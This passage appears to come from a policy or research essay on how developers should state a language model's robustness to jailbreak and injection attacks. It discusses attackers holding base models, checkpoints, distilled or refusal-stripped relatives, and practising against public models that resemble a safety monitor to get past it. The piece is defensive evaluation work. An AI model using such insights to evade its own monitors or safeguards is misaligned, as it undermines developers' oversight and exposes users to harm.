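The last field in the first column is the most informative, because Yang and colleagues made the checkpoints themselves from public materials, so the event that voids the 12% claim had already happened when they ran the test. The figure applies to attackers who don't know about the checkpoint attack or don't bother with it. Such attackers exist, so the figure is still worth reporting, but a developer shouldn't present it as the worst case.

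Both columns assume that the attacker has the target's weights. A company that offers the model only as a service would want a third column for attackers who can only send queries. The closest evidence is the 64% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B with a text prepared on a related model. Because that was a different target, the company should leave the third column's result blank until someone tests its own model.

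### Can a claim depend on secret lineage?

A developer can keep its base model's weights private, or it can build on a public model without disclosing which one. A robustness claim can reasonably depend on the weights staying private if the developer states this, but it shouldn't depend on attackers failing to identify a public base model.

If the target could have come from any of eight public models, hiding which one adds only three bits of uncertainty, which an attacker can overcome with eight times the work.

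Private weights are much harder to guess. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them, as it announced before the model's release. But a developer can't replace leaked weights the way it would replace a leaked key, and it may not notice the leak.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe a choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker one with more. Developers face this choice when attackers might have the base model. Suppose a company is 95% confident in its test results and 90% confident that nobody outside has its base model. If these doubts are independent, it can be only about 86% confident that its target resists the attackers it actually faces, but 95% confident that the target resists attackers who don't have the base model. The second claim is weaker, but readers can see what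 it leaves out and judge the chance of a leak for themselves.

The developer would do better to run the test with the base model. It already has the weights, and if they are private, few others could run the test. If access to the base model barely helps an attacker, the claim no longer needs to depend on keeping the weights secret. If access helps a lot, the developer learns how much damage a leak would do.

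A published list of relatives could tell thieves what to steal, so a claim can instead say that testers held "every ancestor and saved checkpoint" without naming them or revealing where they are. Reviewers can see the full list in confidence. OpenAI already does something similar. Its card summarises an internal report on the safeguards, which includes details too useful to attackers to publish.

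### Whether a new relative ends the claim

The statement that attackers without the base model succeeded 2% of the time in an earlier test remains true after the base model is published. However, the target's users may then also face attackers who have the base model. A claim that states its conditions therefore stays true when a new related model appears, but it may no longer support the decision to keep the target in service.

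A sensible rule is that a claim lapses when attackers obtain a relative that was not on the list and that they couldn't have built from the listed ones within the stated budget. Obtaining the target's unpublished base model would end the claim, but a new refusal-stripped copy of a listed public model usually wouldn't. If every new relative ended a claim, few claims about open models would last a week, because people constantly upload refusal-stripped versions, most of which give attackers nothing they couldn't have made themselves.

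Under this rule, developers benefit from testing against stronger attackers. If the base model's weights leaked, a company that had already tested with them could keep its claim, while one that hadn't would need to run new tests after attackers had started using the weights.

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer keeps testing after release, forecasts the risk one month ahead, and commits to correcting the deployment within that month if the risk is heading for the threshold. The forecast is supposed to allow for safeguards suddenly becoming ineffective, which is roughly what a leak could cause. A planned release of weights is easier to handle because the developer chooses the date and can finish the tests beforehand.

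Robustness claims probably lapse more often because the target changes than because of leaks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that the company has since released a new version with its own system card, so the September results don't automatically apply to its latest model. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, so a claim that lapsed with every update would last only a day. For small changes, it would be enough to rerun the attacks that had worked before and a sample of new ones, and keep the claim if the results stayed within a stated margin. OpenAI already reruns old jailbreaks on new models.

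Lee and colleagues point out that companies building on someone else's model may have no control over its updates. Such a company should state the supplier's model version in its own claim, and treat the claim as void if the model changes without notice.

### Relatives the developer doesn't control

A developer should know its target's ancestors and its own saved checkpoints, but it can't know every fine-tune that customers have made, every copy that rivals have distilled, or every file that someone has stolen. Since any list of individual models would be incomplete, the developer can instead list kinds of relatives, with a limit on each, such as "any model trained on up to 100,000 of the target's answers".

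The developer can then build a model of each kind and give it to its testers. For distilled copies, a large company can easily build a stand-in like Angell and colleagues' student models, but a rival with millions of the original model's answers might train a much closer copy. The claim should therefore state the limit the developer tested, and not suggest that it covers all distilled copies.

It takes less work to give testers the target's weights, its base model and its checkpoints, since an attacker with all of these could make most other related models. But no test is guaranteed to find the best attack, so this reduces the problem of unknown related models without removing it.

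A robustness claim about a whole system should list models related to its filters as well as models related to its main model. OpenAI describes one of Astra's monitors as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", a pair of models whose weights OpenAI has published. They may be similar only in how they work. But if the monitor shares weights or training data with the public models, an attacker could use those models to practise getting past it, much as one could with Cai and colleagues' public screening models.

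Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a safety case. A leaked checkpoint or an unusually faithful copy of the target would be a defeater, and someone who follows model repositories may hear of it before the developer does.

### The case for shorter claims

There are good reasons to require fewer than ten fields. Most readers are customers or executives deciding whether to use a model, and a long list of conditions can make the answer hard for them to find. Conditions also let a company exclude inconvenient attackers until the claim is trivially true. For example, a result that covers only attackers who have no related model weights, make ten attempts and write only in English could be precise but nearly useless.

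Clymer and colleagues' focus on novices is also a reasonable way to choose what to test, because companies have limited time for testing and much of the harm they worry about may come from people with modest skills and budgets. Testing against attackers with stolen checkpoints takes time away from testing the jailbreaks that people share online. Anthropic's reports on distillation also describe labs experimenting on Claude itself and don't mention them practising on copies.

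This is a good argument for leaving out improbable attackers, but public relatives are easy to get. A novice with $30,000 can download a base model or a refusal-stripped version for free, and Jahan and Sun estimated the cost of their distilled copy at $12. Running a gradient attack takes more skill, but novices can do it once someone has packaged the attack as a program. A realistic description of even a weak attacker should therefore include the public relatives. It can usually leave out stolen weights if it says so.

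A complete claim only partly addresses the worry about self-serving exclusions. It lets critics see the exclusions, whereas "near-zero attack success" hides them. But busy readers won't look, and a company could follow the format and still choose conditions that flatter its model. Requiring developers to report results against both the strongest attacker they tested and the one they consider typical would make it harder to do so.

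Cryptographers keep their claims short by giving standard names to standard attackers. A scheme's designers can say that it is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack, and readers can look up the game that defines the attack. Language model developers could similarly name a few common attackers, such as one with every public relative of the target and 1,000 queries to it, or one who also has the private base model. A product page could then give the attacker's name, the success rate and the date in one line, and link to the ten fields.
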